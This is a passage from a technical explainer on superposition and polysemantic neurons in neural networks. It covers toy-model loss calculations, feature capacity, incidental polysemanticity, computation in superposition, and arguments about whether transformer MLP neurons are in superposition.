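Now suppose there is only one hidden unit. The simplest option is to keep x₁ and output zero for x₂. The expected squared error is then the average of x₂², which is p/3 because x₂ is present with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when present.

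A linear hidden unit can do much better by storing the features with opposite signs, h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is present, h is positive, so the first output is correct and the second is zero. If only x₂ is present, h is negative, so the second output is correct and the first is zero. Errors occur only when both features are present, which has probability p². If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, and there are two outputs, so the loss is p²/3. For features present in 10% of inputs, this is a tenth of the loss from dropping one feature.

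This requires the output ReLU. Without it, the second output would be −x₁ instead of zero when only x₁ is active, and the loss would be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature.

The same trick doesn't work with a ReLU neuron. If h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the neuron outputs zero when only x₂ is present, so the network can't recover x₂. When both features are present, x₂ still interferes with recovering x₁. The resulting loss is p/3 + p²/6, which is higher than if the network ignored x₂.

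The neuron could instead add the features, h = x₁ + x₂, with each output equal to h/2. (In the network above, which uses the same weights to compute h and the outputs, both weights would be 1/√2.) If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, both outputs are 0.3. The total loss is half the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is p/3 − p²/4. No other way of computing the outputs from h would lower the loss, because the sum doesn't show which feature produced it.

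| How one hidden unit handles two features | Hidden unit | Loss | Loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps x₁, outputs zero for x₂ | Either | p/3 | 0.033 |
| Keeps x₁, outputs the average of x₂ | Either | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 |
| Opposite signs | Linear | p²/3 | 0.003 |
| Opposite signs | ReLU | p/3 + p²/6 | 0.035 |
| Equal shares | Either | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 |

The second row uses the output bias. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a general formula for the loss of a dropped feature when the bias equals the feature's average. For these features, that loss is p/3 − p²/4, so equal sharing has exactly the same loss as dropping a feature and outputting its average.

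Unequal sharing doesn't help either when features are rare. If the neuron has positive weights a and b for the two features and there are no biases, inputs with a single feature contribute about (p/3) × [1 + (1 − a² − b²)²] to the loss. This is never less than p/3, which is what a neuron dedicated to one feature achieves. So although sharing a linear dimension adds very little loss when features are rare, representing a second feature with a lone ReLU neuron has almost no benefit.

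The point at which sharing starts to reduce the loss depends on details of the data. The opposite-signs code in the linear layer has a lower loss than dropping a feature and using a well-chosen bias when p is below 4/7. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same comparison without that bias for features that are either on or off. Dropping one feature then gives a loss of p and opposite signs give 2p², so opposite signs have the lower loss when p is below 1/2.

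Unequal importance shifts the threshold for sharing much further. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, below 1. Dropping the second gives an expected loss of Ip/3. Storing both with opposite signs gives (1 + I)p²/6, because interference also damages the more important feature. Sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 2I/(1 + I), which is about 0.18 for I = 0.1. An important feature can thus keep a dimension to itself at levels of sparsity where two equally important features would share one.

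Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they trained the linear version with one hidden unit and varied both the sparsity and the second feature's importance. Depending on these settings, the model ignored the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or represented only the second, with sharp boundaries between the three regions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the loss exactly for the case without biases and found a solution the team had missed. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be about 1/√2 for each, which is the equal-shares code above.

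### How three features fit into two neurons

Several ReLU neurons together can do what one cannot. Suppose features A, B and C are simply on or off. Let A excite both neurons, let B excite the first and inhibit the second, and let C do the reverse. With weights of 1 and −1, the activations are:

- A alone: (1, 1)
- B alone: (1, 0)
- C alone: (0, 1)

The output layer can distinguish all three patterns. The output for B is ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which is 1 for B's pattern and 0 for the other two. The output for C is ReLU(h₂ − h₁). The output for A is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where the bias of −1 removes the response to B or C alone. The output layer uses the same weights that encode the features in the hidden layer, as the network requires.

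The code fails when features occur together. If B and C are both present, their weights cancel, neither neuron activates, and the output contains neither feature. When features vary in strength, the bias also removes weak instances of A. But if the features are rare enough, the average error can still be lower than it would be if the network ignored one of the three.

This code makes the neurons hard to label. The first neuron responds equally to A and B, so neither is a better label for it. The network can still tell A and B apart because the second neuron responds differently to them.

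### From five dedicated neurons to none

Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU-hidden version with ten features and five neurons. Each feature was three quarters as important as the one before it, so the tenth was about 7.5% as important as the first. They varied only the sparsity.

| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Features in shared neurons | Features represented in total |
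|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | None | 5 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons | 10 |

When features are present at least half the time, every neuron is monosemantic, but only five of the ten features have a neuron. The network does not represent the other five. A researcher could therefore label every neuron correctly and still miss half the features that matter for the loss.

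At the next level, the three most important features keep their own neurons, and the next three share two neurons in the code described above. As features become rarer, the number of dedicated neurons falls from three to two, then to one, then to none. Interference in a shared code does more harm when it affects an important feature, which is why the most important features keep dedicated neurons the longest.

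The shared codes become more elaborate along the way. The code at 0.15 has no simple description. At 0.12, one of the four shared neurons separates more important features from less important ones. A pair of the other three neurons then identifies each more important feature, and a single neuron identifies each less important one. At 0.04 and below, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each of the ten features has a different pair, each neuron responds to four features.

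These results show that the same training can produce both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in one layer. They also show that polysemantic neurons can represent features in an organized way. In most of these networks, a feature corresponds to a definite set of neurons, and a dedicated neuron is the case where that set has one member.

Small networks of this kind are hard to train well, so Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of each network they showed and picked the one with the lowest loss. They report that typical copies were often similar, but the table is still closer to a list of the best solutions than to a record of what one training run would find. This is a reason to be careful when applying the table to large models, which people train only once.

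The other reason is that researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated some of the paper's experiments before it came out, which is unusually good support for a paper of this kind. But the replicated plots they list all come from the linear version. Kshitij Sachan, one of the Redwood researchers, also found that the boundaries between ignoring, sharing and dedicating looked quite different with other activation functions.

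A feature's frequency probably matters as well as its importance. All ten features here were equally common, but in real data some features are far more common than others. Guo and colleagues trained the linear version with 10,000 equally important features of different frequencies. When the layer was too narrow to represent them all, the more frequent features were more likely to be represented and took up more of the space. If the same holds with a hidden ReLU, features that are both common and important are the most likely to get dedicated neurons.

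### A hidden bias can undo the alignment

The network in these experiments has no bias in its hidden layer, which matters for the results. Elhage and colleagues report that when they allowed one, training made all the hidden biases positive.

The example of two features in two neurons shows why. The rotated code did badly because (x₁ − x₂)/√2 could be negative. Its lowest possible value is −0.71, so adding a bias of 1 keeps that neuron's input to the ReLU positive. The ReLU then leaves it unchanged, the output bias can subtract the extra amount, and the rotated code works perfectly. Because the layer is now linear, giving each feature its own neuron no longer has an advantage over the rotated code.

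In the theory that penalizes activity, a bias like this causes the penalty for mixing. This toy network doesn't penalize activity, so the bias removes the only disadvantage of a mixed code.

Leaving out the hidden bias is only a partial fix. With enough features, the network can approximate a bias by summing small contributions from many of them, because their average is fairly steady. This is partly why the experiment used so few features. The underlying problem is that the network's task is to copy its input, and a hidden ReLU only makes that harder. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a significant mark against the model.

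Ordinary layers usually have hidden biases. They also have to compute things a linear layer can't, so a network that pushed all its neurons into the linear range would fail at its task. A better toy model therefore needs a task in which the ReLU is useful.

### Neurons that compute absolute values

The task that Elhage and colleagues chose was the absolute value. Features now range from −1 to 1 when present, and the network has to output |xᵢ| for each one. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly:

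|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.7, the first neuron is silent and the second has an activation of 0.7. A linear hidden layer can't keep the two signs apart in this way. The network is also free to use different weights for writing and reading:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, training produced the expected solution, in which each feature has one neuron for its positive values and another for its negative values. Each neuron is monosemantic but covers only half of its feature's range. A researcher who found only the neuron for positive values could label it accurately but would still miss half the cases in which the feature is present.

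The larger experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of the absolute values without sharing neurons. Each feature had 80% of the importance of the one before. All the neurons were monosemantic when every feature was always present, and also at p = 0.3. A few became slightly polysemantic at 0.1. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and handled features of low importance, while the others stayed monosemantic. More neurons were highly polysemantic at 0.01, and all of them were by 0.001.

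This is better evidence for dedicated neurons than the copying experiment, because the network can't avoid using its ReLUs. Again, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, here at intermediate levels of sparsity.

Many of the remaining neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture, so it would look monosemantic in a list of top-activating examples. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, where many neurons look clear at their strongest activations and confusing at weaker ones.

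### How one neuron serves two features unequally

The team also traced how the network computes with shared neurons. In one network with little neuron sharing, most of the weights computed the absolute value in the ordinary way, but two pairs of neurons used what the paper calls asymmetric superposition.

Suppose first that a neuron gives two features weights of equal size. Its activation is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which it adds to both outputs. This helps with positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂, but x₁ = 1 on its own also produces a false 1 at the second output, and x₂ = −1 on its own produces a false 1 at the first.

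The trained network used unequal weights instead. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the shared neuron is

A = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and it adds ½A to the first output and 2A to the second.

If x₂ = −1 on its own, A is ½. The second output receives the correct value, 1, but the first receives a false ¼. If x₁ = 1 on its own, A is 2. The first output receives the correct value, 1, but the second receives a false 4. The unequal weights make one error much smaller and the other much larger.

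A second neuron removes the large error. Suppose it responds to positive x₁ and has a weight of −5 to the second output. When x₁ = 1, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. Only the smaller false signal, ¼, remains. However, the second neuron can also suppress a correct response when both features are present. For example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the second output is 0 instead of 1. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together.

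On its own, x₁ has no effect on the second output, because the second neuron cancels it. Someone reading the weights one at a time would miss this. They would label the shared neuron "positive x₁" from its top examples, since its activation exceeds ½ only when x₁ is positive. Because its largest outgoing weight goes to the second output, they would then conclude that x₁ is strong evidence for |x₂|. This is much like the invented wheel-and-snout example, except that gradient descent produced this network.

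A few weights in this network did not fit the explanation. The team believed these weights acted as small biases that apply only under some conditions.

### When rare features still get their own neurons

In both of these experiments, making features rare enough led to shared neurons. A more recent series of papers shows that this doesn't always happen when neurons have to compute.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) began the series. Its toy network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 features, each between −1 and 1 when present. The obvious solution dedicates one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The average loss on an ignored feature is 1/6 when it is present, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which seemed to show that it was sharing neurons to compute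 more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different cause. The original network also passed its input around the neurons through a random embedding, which leaked a little of every feature into the targets of the others. The network gained its advantage by fitting this leakage. The advantage for sparse inputs disappeared with clean targets, and also when the team continued training a network without the leakage it had first been trained with.

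Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then trained the network on the clean task with each feature present only 2% of the time. With the usual squared error loss, it learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. In the copying experiment, features this rare had no dedicated neurons.

When the loss was the fourth power of the error, the network instead learned all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly over the features.

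A higher exponent in the loss penalises ignoring a feature completely more than it penalises a little interference everywhere. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same total squared error. With fourth powers, the single error still contributes 1, but the four smaller ones together contribute only ¼.

The evidence that the network used these shared codes is good because it includes an intervention. The researchers took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons belonging to another feature. For every pair of features with the same number of neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The set of active neurons, rather than their exact values, identified the feature.

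Squared error led to sharing in the absolute-value network but not in the later network, and the output layer may be part of the reason. The absolute-value network has a ReLU there, which removes negative interference, while the later network reads its neurons out linearly. In the calculation for two features in one linear unit, the opposite-signs code had a loss of p²/3 with an output ReLU and 2p/3 without one. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of neurons and the importance of the features. Shi and colleagues conclude from the series that the task, the architecture and the loss have to be studied together, and they warn against inferring a general difference between storing features and computing with them.

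### Comparing the toy networks with real layers

How often a feature must occur to get its own neuron varied widely across these experiments, so they can't be used to predict whether a feature has one from its frequency in real data. When the task was copying, all the neurons were monosemantic down to p = 0.5, and when it was computing absolute values, they were monosemantic down to at least 0.3. With 50 neurons computing ReLUs under squared error, the features that the network learned still had their own neurons at p = 0.02. The numbers of features and neurons also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the task.

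A real layer also has no single value of p, because it represents both common and rare features. A horizontal edge may be present in a large share of image patches, while Elhage and colleagues guess that the name of a particular little-known researcher appears in fewer than one in a million of the tokens a language model processes. The toy results suggest that such a layer would contain a mixture of dedicated and shared neurons, but they don't show in what proportion.

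"Monosemantic" has a clear meaning in these networks because the experimenter assigns one feature to each input coordinate, so we can check any neuron against the complete list of features. No such list exists for a trained image or language model. The toy networks also receive their features already separated, whereas an image model has to compute a dog-snout feature from pixels, and the difficulty of computing it may affect which neurons represent it.

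The ten-feature experiment also makes the simplifying assumption that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues varied this only in the linear version, where features that occurred together tended to take orthogonal directions and features that excluded each other tended to take opposite ones. The calculations with the square and the diamond showed that the combinations in which sources occur can determine whether separate neurons are the most efficient code. The ten-feature experiment therefore doesn't show what a hidden ReLU layer would do with fur, ears and eyes, which usually appear together.

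Finally, these networks have one hidden layer, and the experimenter sets each feature's importance. In a deep network, a feature is important only because later layers use it, and which features they use changes during training.

Elhage and colleagues compare their toy models with one real network, InceptionV1. Its later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons, and the features there, such as floppy ears, are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. The toy models would predict this pattern. But later layers may also have many more features to represent, which would lead more features to share neurons even if each were as common as those in early layers.

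## Why neurons come to respond to several features

In the toy networks, neurons took on several features when the layer had too few neurons for each feature to have its own. This is the best-known cause of polysemantic neurons, but there are others. Two features can settle on the same neuron by accident early in training, even when many neurons are free. A layer with enough dimensions for its features can also spread each one over several neurons. These causes lead to different predictions about which features share a neuron and whether a wider layer would separate them, so finding a polysemantic neuron is little help in identifying the cause.

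### How features compete for dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the problem as one of dividing up a limited supply. They asked what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, and called this fraction its capacity. If Wᵢ is the vector of weights with which feature i enters the layer's neurons, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / (sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all features j, including i)

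A feature whose vector is orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer does not represent has a capacity of 0. Two features with opposite vectors of equal length each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have dot products of −1/2 with each other, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. These three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

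Giving a feature more capacity lowers the loss but leaves less capacity for other features. If each addition helps a feature less than the last, at some point the next addition will lower the loss more if it goes to another feature, so features share dimensions. If returns increase instead, the best division gives some features a full dimension each and the rest none. This explains the sharp boundaries that Elhage and colleagues had found between ignored and fully represented features.

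To work out when each case applies, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose neurons square their inputs, which makes the algebra manageable. The network has to output v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i (here a coefficient in the target, not a weight in the loss). It has fewer neurons than features, and its output is the sum of its neurons' activations plus a constant. Suppose one neuron handles two features with weights of 1. It computes

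(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The first two terms are what the task requires. The third is interference, and it is zero whenever either feature is absent.

For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) × (sum of (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² over all features) + 2 × (sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over ordered pairs i ≠ j)

The first part penalizes representing features too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalizes interference. The number k is the kurtosis of the features, a measure of extreme values that was also used to detect special axes in the residual stream. If a feature is present with probability p and, when present, is uniformly distributed around zero, k is 1.8/p. Rare features therefore have a high kurtosis, which makes the penalty for neglecting them large compared with the penalty for a little interference.

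Sharing never pays in this model when k is 3 or less, which for these features means that p is at least 0.6. Below that, a feature shares dimensions if its importance falls within a certain range, and the range widens as features become rarer. For six features and three neurons, with five features of importance 1 and a sixth whose importance varies, the formulas give these boundaries:

| Probability that a feature is present | Network ignores the sixth feature below | Sixth feature gets a full dimension above |
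|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

Once the sixth feature is 2.5 times as important as the others, it gets a full dimension however rare the features are.

That figure doesn't apply to other networks. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern when they replaced the squares with ReLUs or with GELUs, which are similar to ReLUs but smooth. But in Elhage and colleagues' copying task, with six features in three dimensions, a feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

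A feature can have a full dimension to itself without having a dedicated neuron. In the network with squares, rotating the neurons' inputs leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so a feature with a capacity of 1 may be spread over all the neurons. The capacity theory explains when features have to overlap, but whether features that don't overlap line up with neurons depends on the activation function and the other influences on the axes.

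The theory helps explain how many features a neuron mixes. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any arrangement that uses all the available capacity divides the features into groups, and features interfere only with others in their group. In the copying task, the groups are often small, such as a pair of features pointing in opposite directions. With suitable axes, each neuron would respond to only a few features. In the network with squares, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and every choice of axes leaves neurons that mix many features.

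The difference comes from what each task rewards. One large group can divide its capacity among features in any proportions, but each feature's capacity then determines the length of its vector. Vector lengths can vary freely in small groups, though each group must have a whole number of dimensions. For the task with squares, the best lengths happen to be the ones a large group imposes, so the restriction on length doesn't hurt performance.

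If neurons respond to several features because a layer has too few dimensions, we should find the less important and less common features in shared neurons, and no shared neurons in a layer with enough dimensions.

### Collisions by chance

Neurons can become polysemantic when there is no shortage at all. A group of researchers demonstrated this with an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input, and called the result incidental polysemanticity. Their network has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. Every training input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. The output is ReLU(WWᵀx), where each row Wᵢ of the matrix W holds the weights of feature i on the m neurons. The loss for feature i is

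(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + (sum of ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over the other features j) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights in Wᵢ)

The first term rewards reproducing the feature, the second penalises false outputs for other features, and the third is an L1 penalty, which favours few non-zero weights.

At the start, each feature has small random weights on all the neurons. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Suppose a training step adds 10% to every weight and the penalty then removes 0.025. A weight of 0.3 becomes 0.305, but a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.195, and only weights above 0.25 grow. As the vector Wᵢ approaches its full length, the growth rate falls and this threshold rises. In the end one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

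Two features collide if their largest initial weights are on the same neuron, which has a probability of 1/m for any given pair. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and the larger weight drives the smaller one off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false output. The collision costs nothing, so training has no reason to undo it. Half of all collisions are of this harmless kind, and with n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

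n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

In trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons fell as the number of neurons m grew, as the formula predicts, and the constant of 1/4 was about right. The narrowest network had roughly 64 polysemantic neurons, and the widest, with 16 neurons for every feature, had roughly 4. With 256 features, a network would need more than 16,000 neurons before the expected number dropped below one.

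The capacity theory predicts that features stop sharing neurons once there are as many neurons as features, whereas doubling the layer's width only halves the number of chance collisions. Chance should also pair features regardless of their importance, and retraining the network from different random weights should produce different pairs.

When the work appeared, critics objected that the hidden layer has no activation function to make its axes special. The researchers replied that the L1 penalty does this. In the trained networks, every weight was either zero or close to 1 or −1, so each feature lay on a single neuron, and some neurons had two features. They agreed that without the penalty, the layer could rotate freely and a count of polysemantic neurons would mean little.

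The reply is convincing on that point, but the missing activation function causes another problem. The harmless collisions require a neuron to store two features with opposite signs, which a ReLU neuron can't do because its output is never negative. The mechanism is therefore doubtful for InceptionV1, which uses ReLU, but less so for many current language models, whose neurons can take both signs. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" to the output through its negative activations.

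The other objection was that the training data never contain two features at once. When two colliding features are both present, their contributions cancel and the network outputs neither. One critic predicted that even modest co-occurrence would greatly reduce the number of collisions, perhaps to zero. The researchers agreed that their result was sensitive to co-occurrence and that someone should measure the effect, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely.

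*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some informal evidence from networks with an activation function. It reports tests on small MLPs that had to compute absolute values or logical ANDs and had enough neurons to do so perfectly with one job per neuron. With many training settings, the networks got stuck in slightly worse solutions. Much wider networks reached zero loss, but their neurons were still polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues' smallest network did learn to compute absolute values with one job per neuron, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of training.

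### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons respond to several features, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. It is a fairly specific explanation, since it requires that features correspond to directions and outnumber the dimensions.

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are fewer features than neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a world with 10 million possible features and a layer 10,000 neurons wide. If the network represents only ten of those features, it has more than enough dimensions, but each feature may still be spread over many neurons, which would make every neuron look polysemantic. A researcher could fix this by rotating the axes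 until each feature had its own. If the network represents a million features, no rotation can do this, because there are only 10,000 axes.

A layer might rotate its features away from the neuron axes for two reasons already discussed. A hidden bias can keep ReLUs in the range where they pass inputs through unchanged, so nothing keeps features aligned with individual neurons. Mixing sources can also lower the activity penalty when they never take extreme values together. Adding neurons may not help in either case. Scherlis and colleagues also distinguish rotated features from overlapping ones and set the rotated kind aside. So does a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. It calls rotation a trivial kind of distributed representation because it leaves the geometry of the features unchanged. However, a rotated code is no easier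 to read from individual neurons than an overlapping one until someone finds the rotation.

The same note distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network describes things by combining simpler features. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each of three genres and one for each of four languages. These seven neurons can describe twelve kinds of book, such as fantasy in Hindi. A researcher who treated each kind of book as a feature would count twelve features in seven dimensions and might call this superposition. The "fantasy" neuron would respond to four of those features. If the genres and languages are treated as the features instead, there are seven features and seven monosemantic neurons.

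Other cases don't fit the view that features are directions. A network might use the length of an activation vector as well as its direction. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment on InceptionV1 in which scaling all the activations in one layer changed what later layers represented, even though scaling leaves the direction unchanged. A network that memorises large amounts of arbitrary data might also use something like a dense binary code, in which no single direction has a meaning. The known mathematical constructions of this kind need weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to find them.

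A neuron can also look polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept it represents. Someone who knew little thermodynamics might be puzzled that a neuron tracking entropy responds to both heat and the mixing of two gases. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) attributes most of the apparently arbitrary mixtures in neurons to a pattern called recursive generalization, rather than to superposition.

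### Computing with more features than neurons

Superposition is harder to achieve in a layer of neurons than in a vector that only has to carry information, because the neurons also have to compute results that are accurate enough for later layers to use.

Mathematical work has shown that a neural network can compute more features than it has neurons. The standard problem takes m features, each on or off, and requires the logical AND of every pair. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) credits Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with introducing this problem. The obvious network has a separate neuron for each pair, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), which fires only if both features are present. For 1,000 features, this network needs 499,500 neurons.

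A network can use far fewer neurons if few features are present at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron takes input from a random 5% of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Each neuron then fires only if at least two of its 50 or so features are present. Any two features share about 25 neurons, and the average activation of those neurons indicates whether both features are present.

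If the two features in the pair are the only ones present, all 25 neurons have an activation of 1 and the answer is correctly 1. If just one of the two is present, along with one unrelated feature, only the neurons that also take input from the unrelated feature will fire. That is about 5% of the 25, so the answer is about 0.05 instead of 0, which is close enough. But if one of the two is present along with 20 unrelated features, the answer rises to about 1 when it should still be 0, and the method fails.

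Labeling each neuron with a single feature would not explain this network, because each one responds to any two of about 50 unrelated features. The network also uses far more neurons than the most efficient designs. In one construction, the number of neurons grows only as about m^(2/3), even if the m input features are themselves in superposition. For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, but this omits constants and logarithmic factors that could make the actual number much larger.

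Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on how large a network must be to compute in superposition. Together with known results on storage, these bounds imply an exponential gap between the number of features a layer can store and the number it can compute. A counting argument shows roughly why. The number of almost orthogonal directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a layer can store exponentially many features. But a layer's computation depends on its weights, and a layer with n inputs and n neurons has only n² of them. If each weight has limited precision, the layer can't carry out exponentially many computations chosen independently of one another.

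These proofs concern what networks can do with weights chosen by hand, and training may find different solutions. For example, *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy model trained on the same AND problem and finds dense circuits. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments, whether functions shared neurons depended on the exponent in the loss. Language models normally train on a different kind of loss, so the toy results don't establish which behaviour to expect from them.

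### Linsefors's case against superposition in neurons

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity. A model with spare capacity does not need compression anywhere, so finding no superposition in it would prove little.

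She offers four reasons. The first is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 0.03. This is negligible for two features, but if 100 features are active, their random contributions add up to an error of about 0.3 when reading an absent feature. If the neurons also overlap, they add more error, and the next layer receives the combined error.

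Linsefors had run into this problem in earlier theoretical work with Lucius Bushnaq. Their *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) describes how a large network could contain many small circuits, of which only a few are active on any input. The main source of error was activity leaking from active circuits into inactive ones. Their construction works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and Linsefors expects this to hold for nearly any construction that computes in superposition over several layers. So even if she is wrong about superposition in the neurons, a circuit might still use few enough neurons for a person to study.

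Her second reason is that features must be compressed much more in the residual stream than in the neurons. Each MLP layer usually has four neurons per residual stream dimension, so a model with 32 such layers has 128 neurons per dimension, all writing to the same stream. Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, there would be too few dimensions for each neuron's output to have its own. The stream also has to carry information about the current token and the attention layers' outputs.

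There is direct evidence of crowding at the end of the stream, where the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined this output step in open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, The Decoder reports in *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. The models represented all of their tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions, with overlapping vectors. The overlaps shrank in inverse proportion to the width of the stream, as expected from the geometry of crowded vectors. This supports the part of Linsefors's claim about the stream but doesn't test the part about neurons.

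The third reason is that correcting the errors would probably use up more neurons than it freed. A network can clean up noisy features by passing them through neurons that ignore small values, but those neurons are then unavailable for other work. In theory, the gain can still be large. In one construction, a deep network of width d with error-correcting layers imitates a circuit about d^1.5 wide. For a width of 10,000, that would be a hundredfold gain, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But such results describe how the gain grows for very large networks, and it may be small or absent at the sizes people train. This is probably the weakest of the four reasons, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured in a real model.

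The fourth reason is an empirical result from VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire that splits a model's weights into simpler subcomponents. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in MLP layers than there are neurons. If each subcomponent does one job, the layer has fewer jobs than neurons, so the jobs don't need to share neurons. This is the most direct evidence, but it depends on VPD having found all the subcomponents and divided them correctly. If VPD merged several small mechanisms into one, the count would be too low.

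Even if Linsefors is right, a neuron can still respond to several features. In a layer with fewer features than neurons, the features may not line up with individual neurons, or two may share a neuron by chance. Her argument would rule out only polysemanticity caused by having more features than neurons, which no change of axes could fix.

### How a model can hold more facts than neurons

Language models seem to store far more facts than they have neurons. If each fact were a feature in an MLP layer, the neurons would have to be in superposition. Linsefors discusses this as an obvious challenge to her view, and a good answer is that a fact doesn't have to be a feature.

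Storing facts takes weights, and each neuron has thousands of weights. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models stored F facts with a number of parameters roughly proportional to F log F, which is close to the theoretical optimum. The logarithm reflects the information in each fact. Picking one answer out of a million, for example, takes about 20 bits. If the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, a neuron has at least 8,192 weights, half for reading and half for writing. At one bit per weight, the neuron could store about 400 such facts.

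Neurons that each represent one feature could store facts in combination. For example, a model could have 200 neurons that each represent a country and 10 that each represent a property, such as "capital" or "currency". The France neuron adds 1 to the score of each of ten answers, including "Paris" and "euro". The capital neuron adds 1 to the score of every capital city. When someone asks for the capital of France, both neurons fire, "Paris" scores 2, and no other answer scores more than 1. Together, the 210 neurons store 2,000 facts. If the residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are answers, the answers' representations have to overlap there, even though none of the neurons is in superposition.

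Shone and Dunlap found something similar in real models. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. The neuron that adds "John" does so for two unrelated facts that share that answer, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

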